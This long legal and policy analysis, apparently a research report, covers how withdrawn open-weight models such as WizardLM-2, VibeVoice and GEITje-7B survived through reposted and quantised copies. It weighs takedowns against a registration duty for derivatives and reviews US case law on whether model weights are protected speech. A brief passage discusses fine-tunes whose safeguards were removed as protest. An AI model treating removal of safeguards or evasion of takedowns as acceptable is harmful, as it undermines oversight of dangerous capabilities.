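In April 2024 a Microsoft research team based in China published WizardLM-2, whose largest version was a fine-tune of the French open model Mixtral 8x22B. The team deleted it within hours because they had skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority reported that even the WizardLM Discord channel seemed to contain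 a link to a list of copies.

Microsoft had released WizardLM-2-8x22B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably allows anyone to copy, alter and republish it. The team's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM*, shows no public models, but alpindale's copy, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still getting 9,808 downloads a month in July 2026.

Companies also hosted WizardLM-2. OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, had put it online just before the withdrawal. It then published its own toxicity tests, the kind of testing the developer had skipped. Another commercial host offers alpindale's copy, according to Featherless' *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

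In 2025 Microsoft withdrew another derivative, VibeVoice-TTS, a speech generator built on Qwen. It released the model on 25 August and removed the code on 5 September because people were using it in ways the company had not intended, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Volunteers maintained a copy of the code and added unofficial tools for fine-tuning (brenth82, *VibeVoice*), so the withdrawal led to a version that was easier to alter.

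LeeAeron republished the larger version's weights as *VibeVoice-7B*, using a copy from the Chinese site ModelScope. That upload had 64 downloads in a month, while cstr's *VibeVoice-7B-GGUF*, a set of mostly quantised copies, had 1,890. Searching only for exact copies would have missed most of the remaining use of VibeVoice.

In a similar case, Microsoft released the image model Mage-Flow under the permissive MIT licence on 22 July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). The official weights have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but a user's upload, M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow*, is an identical copy.

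### A Dutch derivative that its maker deleted

GEITje-7B was a hobby project by Edwin Rijgersberg, who further trained the open model Mistral 7B on 10 billion tokens of Dutch text. The data included books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. In January 2025 the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN got the model taken offline, after removing the dataset the previous summer. Rijgersberg had argued that the law allows text mining for scientific research. BREIN answered that the source was illegal and that the model was available for commercial use. None of the weights remain on the project's page, according to Hugging Face's *GEITje-7B-chat*.

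About a week later, BREIN asked the maker of a second Dutch derivative of Mistral 7B where the training data came from, and made clear that it would sue unless the maker withdrew the model. The maker took the model offline without further discussion.

These demands worked much better than the others, probably because BREIN could find the makers and each of them controlled the main copy. The demands could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. They also did little to reduce the supply of Dutch models. TorrentFreak's *LLM Taken Down Following Legal Pressure from Anti-Piracy Group* (2025) reports that Rijgersberg noted many others were available. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, repeating GEITje's training would cost about $900.

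| Case | Demand or withdrawal | Spread by then | Availability afterwards | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS, 1999–2004 | Letters, then injunctions | At least 118 web pages when the first lawsuit began | Nearly 500 links on one list by July 2000 | About 25 of 66 sites came down after letters; *2600* stopped posting the program |
| Liberator, 2013 | State Department letter | Over 100,000 downloads | BitTorrent and foreign sites | Closed the original source |
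| LLaMA, 2023 | Copyright notices | Several torrents | Still on torrents | Notice applied to 403 GitHub repositories |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Developer deleted its own copy | Several people had downloaded it | 9,808 downloads a month from one copy in 2026 | No official copy |
| VibeVoice-TTS, 2025 | Developer removed the code | Copies on at least two model sites | Volunteer version of the code; quantised weights | No official code |
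| GEITje-7B, 2025 | Demand from a rights group | Unknown | Original page empty; similar models available | Maker deleted the weights |

### Why the demands lost force

Every copy of a digital file works as well as the original, so a ban has to remove nearly all of them. If an authority had a 95% chance of removing each of the 118 DeCSS pages, independently of the others, its chance of removing them all would be 0.95<sup>118</sup>, or about 0.2%. The industry's letters brought down about 38% of the sites that received them, and new copies kept appearing.

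Some of those copies were in countries where an American order had no direct force, and others came from people nobody could identify. The California court worried that a defendant who was anonymous or too poor to pay damages could destroy a trade secret and leave nobody to hold liable. Whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan fits that description, but Rijgersberg does not, because he published under his own name in the country where BREIN operates.

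It's unclear how much attention the orders themselves attracted, because none of the sources gives comparable download counts from before and after an order. The protests over DeCSS were a response to the lawsuit, but the Liberator's 100,000 downloads came before the State Department acted, when the gun was already in the news.

Licences matter most in the cases closest to ordinary open-weight models. Microsoft's licence allowed people to repost WizardLM-2 and companies to sell access to it, whereas anyone who reposted DeCSS or the leaked LLaMA weights risked a lawsuit. LeeAeron argues on the VibeVoice page that its licence also permits reposting, and invites any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. A developer who discovers a serious fault in a model after publishing it under such a licence can ask people to stop sharing it, but has little basis for forcing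 them to.

### A ban and a registration duty fail differently

A ban is meant to stop people from getting a file, but if even one copy in 100 survives, a determined person can still download it. A register is useful even when it is incomplete. If it lists only half of all derivatives, officials can still warn half the makers about a backdoor in the base model. Copies that survive a takedown don't make the register less complete as long as someone has filed for them, and a single entry could cover any number of identical copies.

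A registration duty therefore fails only to the extent that people don't file. Criminals mostly wouldn't, but the cases suggest that not everyone who reposts a withdrawn model wants to hide. Alpindale's page lists the developer, the base model and the licence. M-vdBerg says where the Mage-Flow copy came from, provides checksums (short codes calculated from a file, which change if its contents do) and offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks. These uploaders volunteered much of what a light register would require, although their account names may not be enough to identify them.

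They had little to fear because their licences allowed what they were doing. If officials used the register to decide which models to order offline, people would be much less willing to file. The people who kept DeCSS online in defiance of a lawsuit would have been very unlikely to give the court their addresses. A legislature that wants a reasonably full register would do better to keep it separate from any power to ban ordinary derivatives, or at least to make that power narrow and predictable.

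Honest filers can also supply poor information. OctoAI hosted WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which was accurate but could have described many other models. Officials searching for "WizardLM-2" would not have found it.

### What companies and hosts stopped carrying

Removing most copies of a file still makes it less convenient to get for people who won't search very hard. It also affects what businesses are willing to offer. By the time of the New York trial, hundreds of manufacturers had licences for CSS, and two companies were planning licensed DVD players for Linux, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Linux users had defended DeCSS partly by arguing that they had no lawful way to play their discs. Companies with products to sell chose the licensed technology, although it is unclear how much the court orders influenced them.

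Large hosts routinely act on legal demands. According to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*, GitHub removed more than 31,000 projects in 2024 after about 2,000 valid copyright notices, or roughly 15 projects per notice.

Hosts also remove files under their own rules. Thingiverse, a site for 3D designs, took down gun files after the Newtown school shooting, months before the State Department's letter (AIwire, 2013). 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. These removals did not require a court, but they were uneven, and users could move elsewhere. Defense Distributed had set up its own library for designs that Thingiverse rejected, and the Liberator's 100,000 downloads came from that library.

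Some commercial hosts kept WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, but the withdrawal did not by itself oblige anyone else to remove the model. Hosts and companies respond mainly to legal risk and their own rules, so they would probably take a registration requirement seriously if the law penalised them for ignoring it.

### How model weights differ from earlier software

Model weights are much larger files than DeCSS, which an expert witness downloaded in seconds in 2000. The largest WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 GB at 16 bits each and would take a little over six hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Kaplan heard evidence that two people had swapped films over the internet in about six hours, with little need to attend to their computers, and treated this as a real threat to the studios. The quantised copy by praxeswolf0d, in *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*,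 is about 80 GB and would take under two hours on the same connection.

The very largest models are harder to circulate. The 5.6-terabyte model mentioned earlier would take about five days to download over the same connection, and few people could store it, so there would be fewer private copies from which to restore it if the main hosts removed it. But most fine-tuning involves much smaller models, which are about as easy to share as films. Mistral released both its first 7-billion-parameter model and Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, and 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* described the 7-billion-parameter model as impossible to delete.

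Running a large model is harder than storing it. Any ordinary Windows computer could run DeCSS, but a large model needs far more memory. One uploader on Hugging Face makes quantised copies of models, including WizardLM-2, to run on two consumer graphics cards with a combined 48 GB of memory. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, so the uploader can keep at most 2.7 bits per weight, which generally reduces quality somewhat. A model with 2.78 trillion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, or 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB each, which would rent for a total of about $54 an hour. A criminal group could afford that, but would probably have to rent the chips from a company that keeps customer records. Neither DeCSS nor the gun files required users to do so.

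Hosting is also more concentrated than it was when the film industry had to write to dozens of separate websites about DeCSS. A single notice to GitHub covered 403 copies of llama-dl. Hugging Face could use checksums to find every identical copy of a file on its site, but they would miss quantised or fine-tuned versions, because any change to the weights changes the checksum. ModelScope is another large host. It meets many of the same needs in China, where Hugging Face is blocked, and LeeAeron's copy of VibeVoice shows how easily a model can move between the two sites.

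Withdrawn models may also go out of date faster than software like PGP, which volunteers kept improving for years because they had its source code. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model but can't rebuild it with a new design, because they lack the original training data. People who kept WizardLM-2 could adjust it but had no good way to produce a successor to match newer models.

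There is little evidence on how quickly withdrawn models fall out of use. More than two years after its withdrawal, WizardLM-2 was marginal but still in demand, with 9,808 monthly downloads, about 0.3% of the 3 million that gpt-oss-120b was getting. If a model is dangerous mainly because it is better than anything else available, a takedown that delays wide use by a year could be useful even if copies survive. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as capable of that after better models appear.

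## Whether model weights are protected speech in the United States

No American court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech, so anyone who challenged a duty to register open-weight models would have to build on cases about other kinds of files. Developers of encryption software argued against the export rules on the ground that their programs were speech. The publishers of *2600* made the same argument when they appealed against the order to take down DeCSS, and the group behind the Liberator gun files used it later.

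A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it doesn't, the legislature can regulate the activity fairly freely. If it does, the court must choose a test for the law. Strict scrutiny applies to laws aimed at what people say. It requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law, and the government usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that have another aim and restrict speech only incidentally. The usual version comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. It requires a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a law that restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Governments often pass this test.

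### The encryption cases

The engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said it did not control the book, but it decided that a diskette containing the same code was a munition and needed an export licence.

Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government. The judge assumed that source code could be speech but found that the department restricted the diskette because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. The judge therefore applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question. As a trial ruling, *Karn* binds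 no other court, but later judges have mostly reasoned the same way.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or a paper describing it. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him by two votes to one, although the victory was temporary. The court held that encryption source code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that forbids speech until the government permits it.

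The court in *Bernstein* decided less than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the latest appeals court ruling on the subject, Krause (2026) points out that the *Bernstein* majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and to review each other's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code (compiled programs), because nobody had offered evidence that people used it to communicate. The dissenting judge thought even source code was mainly a tool for building things.

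The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Accounts of what happened next differ. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post the code. Krause writes that the rehearing became moot, and Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, agree and attribute this to a change in the encryption rules.

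The dates make mootness the more likely explanation. By 1999 the State Department no longer ran the controls, and in January 2000 a notice rule replaced the licence that Bernstein had challenged. The appeals court returned the case to the trial judge, and Bernstein then challenged the new rules. The judge dismissed the case in October 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. The 1999 opinion therefore has no legal force, even in California, where many AI companies are based.

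Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It said courts should consider what the code does only when they test the regulation, and that they should apply intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without applying that test. *Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and it is the best surviving precedent for people who publish code. But Junger never won a ruling that the export rules were unconstitutional.

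### DeCSS on appeal

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 Second Circuit case about the program DeCSS, Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600*, challenged a copyright law that bans the distribution of tools for breaking copy protection. The court accepted that both source code and object code are speech when one programmer uses them to convey information to another, but it upheld the ban. The law applied to DeCSS because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a disc, and the court held that this capability is not speech.

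The court also distinguished commands to a computer, which are never protected, from communication to someone who only uses the program, which is sometimes protected, depending on whether the user thinks about what it conveys. It drew on *Vartuli*, a case from the previous year about software that generated signals for customers to trade currency futures. Those signals were not protected because the sellers meant customers to follow them without using their own judgement. A program also doesn't become speech just because the user has to click a mouse before it does its job.

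*Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The D.C. Circuit took the same approach in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), another challenge to the copyright law. The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive but still won under intermediate scrutiny.

### The gun files

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015 over the order to take down its gun files. A year later the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the export rules while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. The department settled in 2018. As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey's attorney general then sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, and the state legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person digital instructions "that may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun.

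The group challenged both measures, and the parties argued for years over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously ruled against the group. It accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does. Under the ruling, purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, gets no protection. A publisher who wants protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider what kind of code it is, what it is for, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

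The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. A rule protecting all code as speech would also cover viruses and ransomware. The court thought code was closer to navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products, like compasses.

Defense Distributed lost because it didn't explain in its complaint what each gun file did or communicated. It only listed file formats and stated that every file had technical, artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered the group a chance to add the explanation, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive scrutiny if they are.

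Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the group's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), see the ruling as a break with a 25-year consensus among appeals courts. The difference they describe is real, though they have every reason to make it look wide because they are asking the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. In the Sixth Circuit, functional source code gets First Amendment coverage, and the government then has to justify its rule. The Third Circuit requires the code's author to prove that it expresses something before the government has to justify anything. They add that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's approach within about two weeks and refused temporary relief to another publisher.

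New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court asked for a response anyway, which suggests that at least one justice took some interest, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

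| Case | Rule challenged | What the court decided | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, 1996 | Export licence for source code on a diskette | Assumed the code was speech; upheld the rule | Binds no other court |
| *Bernstein*, 1999 | Export licence for publishing encryption code | Encryption source code is speech; the licence was a prior restraint | Withdrawn |
| *Junger*, 2000 | The same export rules | Source code is protected; the rules must face intermediate scrutiny | Binding in four states |
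| *Corley*, 2001 | Ban on tools that break copy protection | Code that programmers can read is speech; upheld the ban | Binding in three states |
| *Defense Distributed*, 2026 | Ban on giving gun-printing code to unlicensed people | Purely functional code is not covered; the publisher must show expression | Binding in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware; petition pending |

### How function leads to intermediate scrutiny

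Most code both expresses something and does something, so these courts had to decide which aspect the government was regulating. The simplest test is the comparison in *Karn*, where the State Department allowed export of the book but not the diskette, though both contained the same ideas. It was evidently worried about a file that someone could run. If it had banned the book too, Karn would have had a much stronger argument that it was suppressing knowledge of encryption.

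A rule aimed at what a file does faces intermediate scrutiny rather than none because it can still make it harder for programmers to share ideas. Atkinson and colleagues note that the government then has to show that the harm it wants to prevent is real and that its rule will reduce it, and has to leave people other good ways to communicate.

If a law covered published weights but not the technical paper, training code or dataset, a researcher could still explain everything about how the model was made. That would be strong evidence that the law is aimed at running the model. A law that also covered the paper would look much more like censorship.

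### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the code cases don't help people who publish weights. Programmers write source code partly for each other, whereas weights mainly control how a machine responds to an input. To illustrate this, Rozenshtein prints the source code of a toy model next to its weights, which are a list of numbers. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. In this respect weights resemble object code more than source code.

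Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech merely because people learn a lot about a model from having them, borrowing an argument that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made against *Junger*. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, and robbing a bank teaches a person a lot about robbing banks, so if teaching people about itself were enough to make a thing speech, everything would be speech. The Third Circuit used the same argument in 2026.

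Another reply is that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings, which are also meaningless to most people. Rozenshtein accepts that such data may be protected but says that people use weights mainly to generate text rather than to describe something.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Rozenshtein and the legal scholars Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defends California's SB 1047. It adds that no human writes a model's weights, because they are produced by a training process that a developer sets up. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise concludes that distributing weights is conduct rather than speech.

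None of these writers could rely on a court ruling about model weights, but the Third Circuit's questions give a fair idea of how a court might decide the issue.

| What the court asks | An ordinary upload of weights | Facts that would help the uploader |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read directly | A small model designed for people to inspect |
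| How do people use it? | They load it into software and generate text | Researchers study the weights themselves |
| Who is communicating with whom? | The uploader supplies a file for other people's machines | The uploader is addressing specialists who can analyse it |
| What is it for? | Running the model | Demonstrating a research finding, or protesting against a law |
| What does it communicate? | Nothing obvious until someone runs it | A viewpoint or style that the maker chose and can describe |

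Most derivatives on Hugging Face would have a weak case here. Someone who uploads a 4-bit copy of Qwen so that it fits on a laptop has a purely practical purpose. A research group that published a model to show other specialists how it stores facts would have a much stronger case, and could offer the kind of evidence that persuaded the *Bernstein* majority.

An uploader might do slightly better in the Second or Sixth Circuit. The Second Circuit's decision in *Corley* covers even object code when programmers can get information out of it, and specialists can now extract some information from weights, with a lot of effort. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger* is more favourable in general, but it concerns source code and relies on the fact that programmers use source code to communicate with each other. Hardly anyone uses weights that way. In either circuit, a rule aimed at what models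 do would still face only intermediate scrutiny.

Salib and colleagues think SB 1047 would have passed that test easily. Preventing mass casualties is clearly a substantial interest, and the bill restricted releases only when the developer could not certify that a model was reasonably safe. They think the bill would have failed if officials had rejected every safety certificate without reading them.

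### Language models as pure speech

In July 2024 the lawyer Michel Paradis set out the opposite view. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the code cases are the wrong starting point because weights aren't code. An AI system has algorithms, which carry out operations, and weights, which are the data those operations use. Courts can treat the algorithms as instructions and apply intermediate scrutiny. But the weights of a language model encode a huge body of writing, and the people who choose that writing exercise judgement, as an editor does. If the writing is speech and the choosing is speech, Paradis sees no reason why the result should lose protection. (Paradis makes no such claim for models trained on protein structures or moves in the game of Go.)

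Paradis relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that month on state laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said that compiling other people's speech is expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it on an enormous scale.

Paradis argues that being unreadable to people does not disqualify model weights as protected speech, because nobody can read the pits on a CD or the raw numbers in a digital photograph, and both carry protected speech. The Supreme Court has never limited strict scrutiny to speech with a clear meaning, and it protects instrumental music.

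The CD comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CD plays back what a musician recorded and a photograph shows what someone photographed, while a language model produces text that its developer never saw, often on subjects the developer knows nothing about. Paradis concedes that models transform their source material far more than a compressed file does, but found nothing in existing law that made this difference matter.

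The Third Circuit has since considered an argument much like Paradis's. Defense Distributed's lawyers described the gun files as "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves, and cited two Supreme Court cases that seem to treat information as speech. Judge Krause replied that one case concerned a recorded conversation about union negotiations, which was plainly speech. In the other, the Supreme Court had assumed that the information was a mere commodity and struck the law down because it discriminated by viewpoint. A court that follows the Third Circuit would ask what a particular set of weights communicates, and calling the weights data would not settle whether they are speech.

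The distinction between data and algorithm is also less useful for language models than for most software. The program that runs a model is short, and thousands of models can share it. The weights may be data in a computer scientist's sense, but they account for almost all the differences in what those models write.

Paradis compares a law on the size or design of language models to a law on the colours in a photograph, and thinks both should face strict scrutiny. If the Supreme Court adopted this view, laws that use compute thresholds, such as SB 53, would be much harder to defend.

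### Outputs and the people who read them

A different argument starts from the text a model produces. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that this text is protected whether or not anyone counts as its speaker, because Americans have a right to receive information. The leading example is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down because it burdened the addressee's rights. Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in the shop, because booksellers facing that liability would stock fewer books and the public would have access to fewer.

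*Lamont* could help users of open-weight models because the decision didn't depend on the foreign publisher's rights. An American who downloads Qwen could claim a right to read its answers without arguing that Alibaba has constitutional rights. But the decision may not extend to text generated by a model, because people wrote the magazine in *Lamont*, as Barthold acknowledges.

Atkinson and colleagues think that difference is decisive. In their view, a model has no intention to communicate, so its output isn't speech and people have little right to receive it. Salib and colleagues take a middle position. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about, and can name a favourite Beatle that nobody at the company prefers. They argue that such answers aren't any person's expression, and that the model is better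 understood as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech does.

The First Amendment can give substantial protection to a tool used for speech, even if the tool is not itself speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not justify banning the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is unprotected. He also accepts that a limit on distributing weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using a model, but he responds that most people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and never need the weights.

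That works less well for derivatives. Many fine-tunes on Hugging Face aren't offered as a hosted service, so people have to download the weights to use them. For those models, a ban on distribution is in practice a ban on use. A user would have a much weaker complaint against a rule that left the file available.

### What courts have said about AI

Judges have begun to consider whether model outputs are speech, but in cases about chatbots rather than published weights. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. A teenager killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots, and his mother sued. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did allow the company to invoke its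 users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other courts.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which she asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold objects that developers make many such choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. He also compares a chatbot to a Jackson Pollock painting, which is protected although Pollock didn't know where each drop would land. The comparison is fair as a response to the need for some human choice, but Pollock saw the finished painting before he showed it to anyone, while a chatbot's developer usually doesn't see its answers before users do.

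The argument that editorial choices are protected speech has had mixed results elsewhere. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is sharply critical of the ruling, reports that a federal court in San Jose refused in August to block a California law on social media feeds. The court treated a company's decisions to block posts as protected speech, but not its recommendations. If choosing which posts to recommend isn't expressive, it is harder to argue that choosing training data is expressive.

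More rulings are likely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a federal case in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of people, according to Techdirt's *strict scrutiny*. Neither case appears to have produced a First Amendment decision yet. A ruling on outputs wouldn't settle the status of weights. Trevino and Nikolich, for example, think that listeners may have rights in a model's outputs but that the weights are unprotected.

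### Whether a fine-tune has a stronger claim than its base

Paradis gives the example of one model trained only on Fox News transcripts and another trained only on MSNBC's. Their descriptions of the same events would be very different because their makers chose different data. Fine-tuning an existing model on a single channel's transcripts is cheap and easy, though few people train a model on them from scratch.

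Some fine-tuned models have a better claim to protection than the models they came from. Atkinson and colleagues think almost no output of a general model is protected, but they accept that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs the model towards a particular output. They add that a trivial filter wouldn't be enough, because every model would then qualify.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also show a more personal kind of choice, because the training data can be small enough for one person to read in full. Reading 1,000 examples of 500 words each takes about four days, at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. At the same rate, reading the 15 trillion tokens used to train a typical base model would take roughly 250,000 years. Developers of base models deliberately choose sources and how the finished model should behave, but no editor has read all the training data.

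An adapter may have the strongest claim to protection as speech, because its file contains only what the modifier's training added. With a full fine-tune of an Alibaba model, a government lawyer could argue that nearly everything in the file is Alibaba's work. But an adapter does nothing without its base model, and its numbers are just as unreadable as a full model's.

The claim to speech protection is much stronger for some derivatives than for others. A model that imitates Xi Jinping singing, like the ones Hugging Face removed, is recognisable satire. A fine-tune that writes in the voice of a political movement expresses a viewpoint, and so does the "hate bot" that Hacker and Holweg worry about, since American law protects most hateful speech. But a model fine-tuned to sort invoices has no message, and quantising a model doesn't add one. A merge that a computer selected for its benchmark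 scores is barely a form of self-expression.

Removing a model's safeguards is harder to classify, because some people who do it object to what they see as censorship by AI companies, and publishing the modified model could be a form of protest. Rozenshtein accepts this possibility but thinks courts would still uphold a restriction if it served an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. A model published in protest is just as useful to someone who wants to build a weapon as the same model published for another reason.

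How the law is worded may therefore matter more than how expressive the model is. A registration duty covering every published derivative, or every one above a compute threshold, would treat the Fox News model and the invoice sorter alike, so even a modifier with a very strong First Amendment claim could probably get only intermediate scrutiny. A duty limited to models fine-tuned on political material would invite strict scrutiny.

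A duty triggered by the removal of safeguards falls between these, because officials would have to judge a model by the answers it gives. Barthold would call that regulation of content, while Salib and colleagues would say it concerns a dangerous capability. The government would have a stronger case if it tested only for things like instructions for making weapons, since courts have long let it punish people who give out instructions for serious crimes. A test that also counted refusals to discuss race or religion would be much harder to defend.

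## Whether a duty to register burdens speech

A court might accept that publishing a model's weights is speech, for example when a fine-tune expresses a political view. The government would then describe a duty to register as paperwork, because it doesn't forbid the speech. A challenger could object that the duty makes people deal with the government before they speak, takes away their anonymity, and forces them to state things they would rather keep private.

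Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Registration is easier to defend than a ban or a licence, but courts have struck down registration duties that looked harmless, including one that applied to people who published software.

### Filing before speaking

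*Thomas v. Collins* (1945) concerned a Texas law that required paid union organisers to obtain a card from the state before asking anyone to join a union. The state argued that the requirement merely identified organisers, because officials had to give a card to anyone who supplied a name and proof of working for a union. R. J. Thomas, president of the United Automobile Workers, went to Texas to speak to oil refinery workers, deliberately didn't apply for a card, and invited his audience to join. A Texas court sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, holding that a state generally can't make people register before they give a public speech for a lawful cause. It added that a state could reasonably require registration from someone who collected money or subscriptions.

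In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people needed a permit from the mayor to promote a cause door to door. Jehovah's Witnesses had challenged the rule, and the vote was eight to one. The permit was free and the mayor issued it routinely, but the rule took away canvassers' anonymity and prevented spontaneous visits, and some people object on principle to asking permission to talk to their neighbours. The Court suggested that the village might have been able to defend a permit rule limited to selling and fundraising.

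So a duty to register can be unconstitutional even if registration is free and nobody is refused. It is less clear how far these cases help someone who uploads a model, because both were about face-to-face persuasion, which the Court protects very strongly. The loss of spontaneity also matters less for a fine-tune, since even the $10 example described earlier takes three hours of computing, and a short form would add little delay.

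### Registering the publishers of trading software

The closest precedents concern software that advised people on trading commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. US law requires "commodity trading advisors" to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and defines them broadly enough to include many people who only publish advice.

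The Supreme Court had avoided a similar question about advice on shares in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an investment adviser because of criminal misconduct, and the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop him from publishing an investment newsletter. The majority held that the statute didn't cover newsletters that give every subscriber the same advice, so it didn't have to decide whether the registration rule was constitutional. Justice Byron White and two colleagues would have decided that question in Lowe's favour. White argued that government may license people who exercise judgement for a particular client, but that requiring a licence to give advice without such a relationship amounts to requiring a licence to publish.

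The commodities statute has a narrower exclusion for publishers, so the courts could not avoid the question as easily. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), several publishers of books, newsletters, websites and software asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to rule that they did not have to register. One of them, Robert Miner, sold a program that analysed price data supplied by the user and sometimes produced a signal to buy or sell. Users chose some settings but entered no information about their finances, and anyone who entered the same data and settings got the same result. Another, Stephen Briese, had written a program that produced trading signals for pairs of currencies, but had stopped selling it for fear of breaking the registration rule.

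Registrants paid $100 a year, took four hours of ethics training in the first year, kept records that the CFTC could inspect, and filed whatever reports it asked for. The Federalist Society's *The CFTC vs. the First Amendment* (1997), a hostile account, also lists fingerprinting as a requirement. The CFTC could reject an applicant for past offences, "moral turpitude" or other "good cause". Publishing without registering was a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for an individual.

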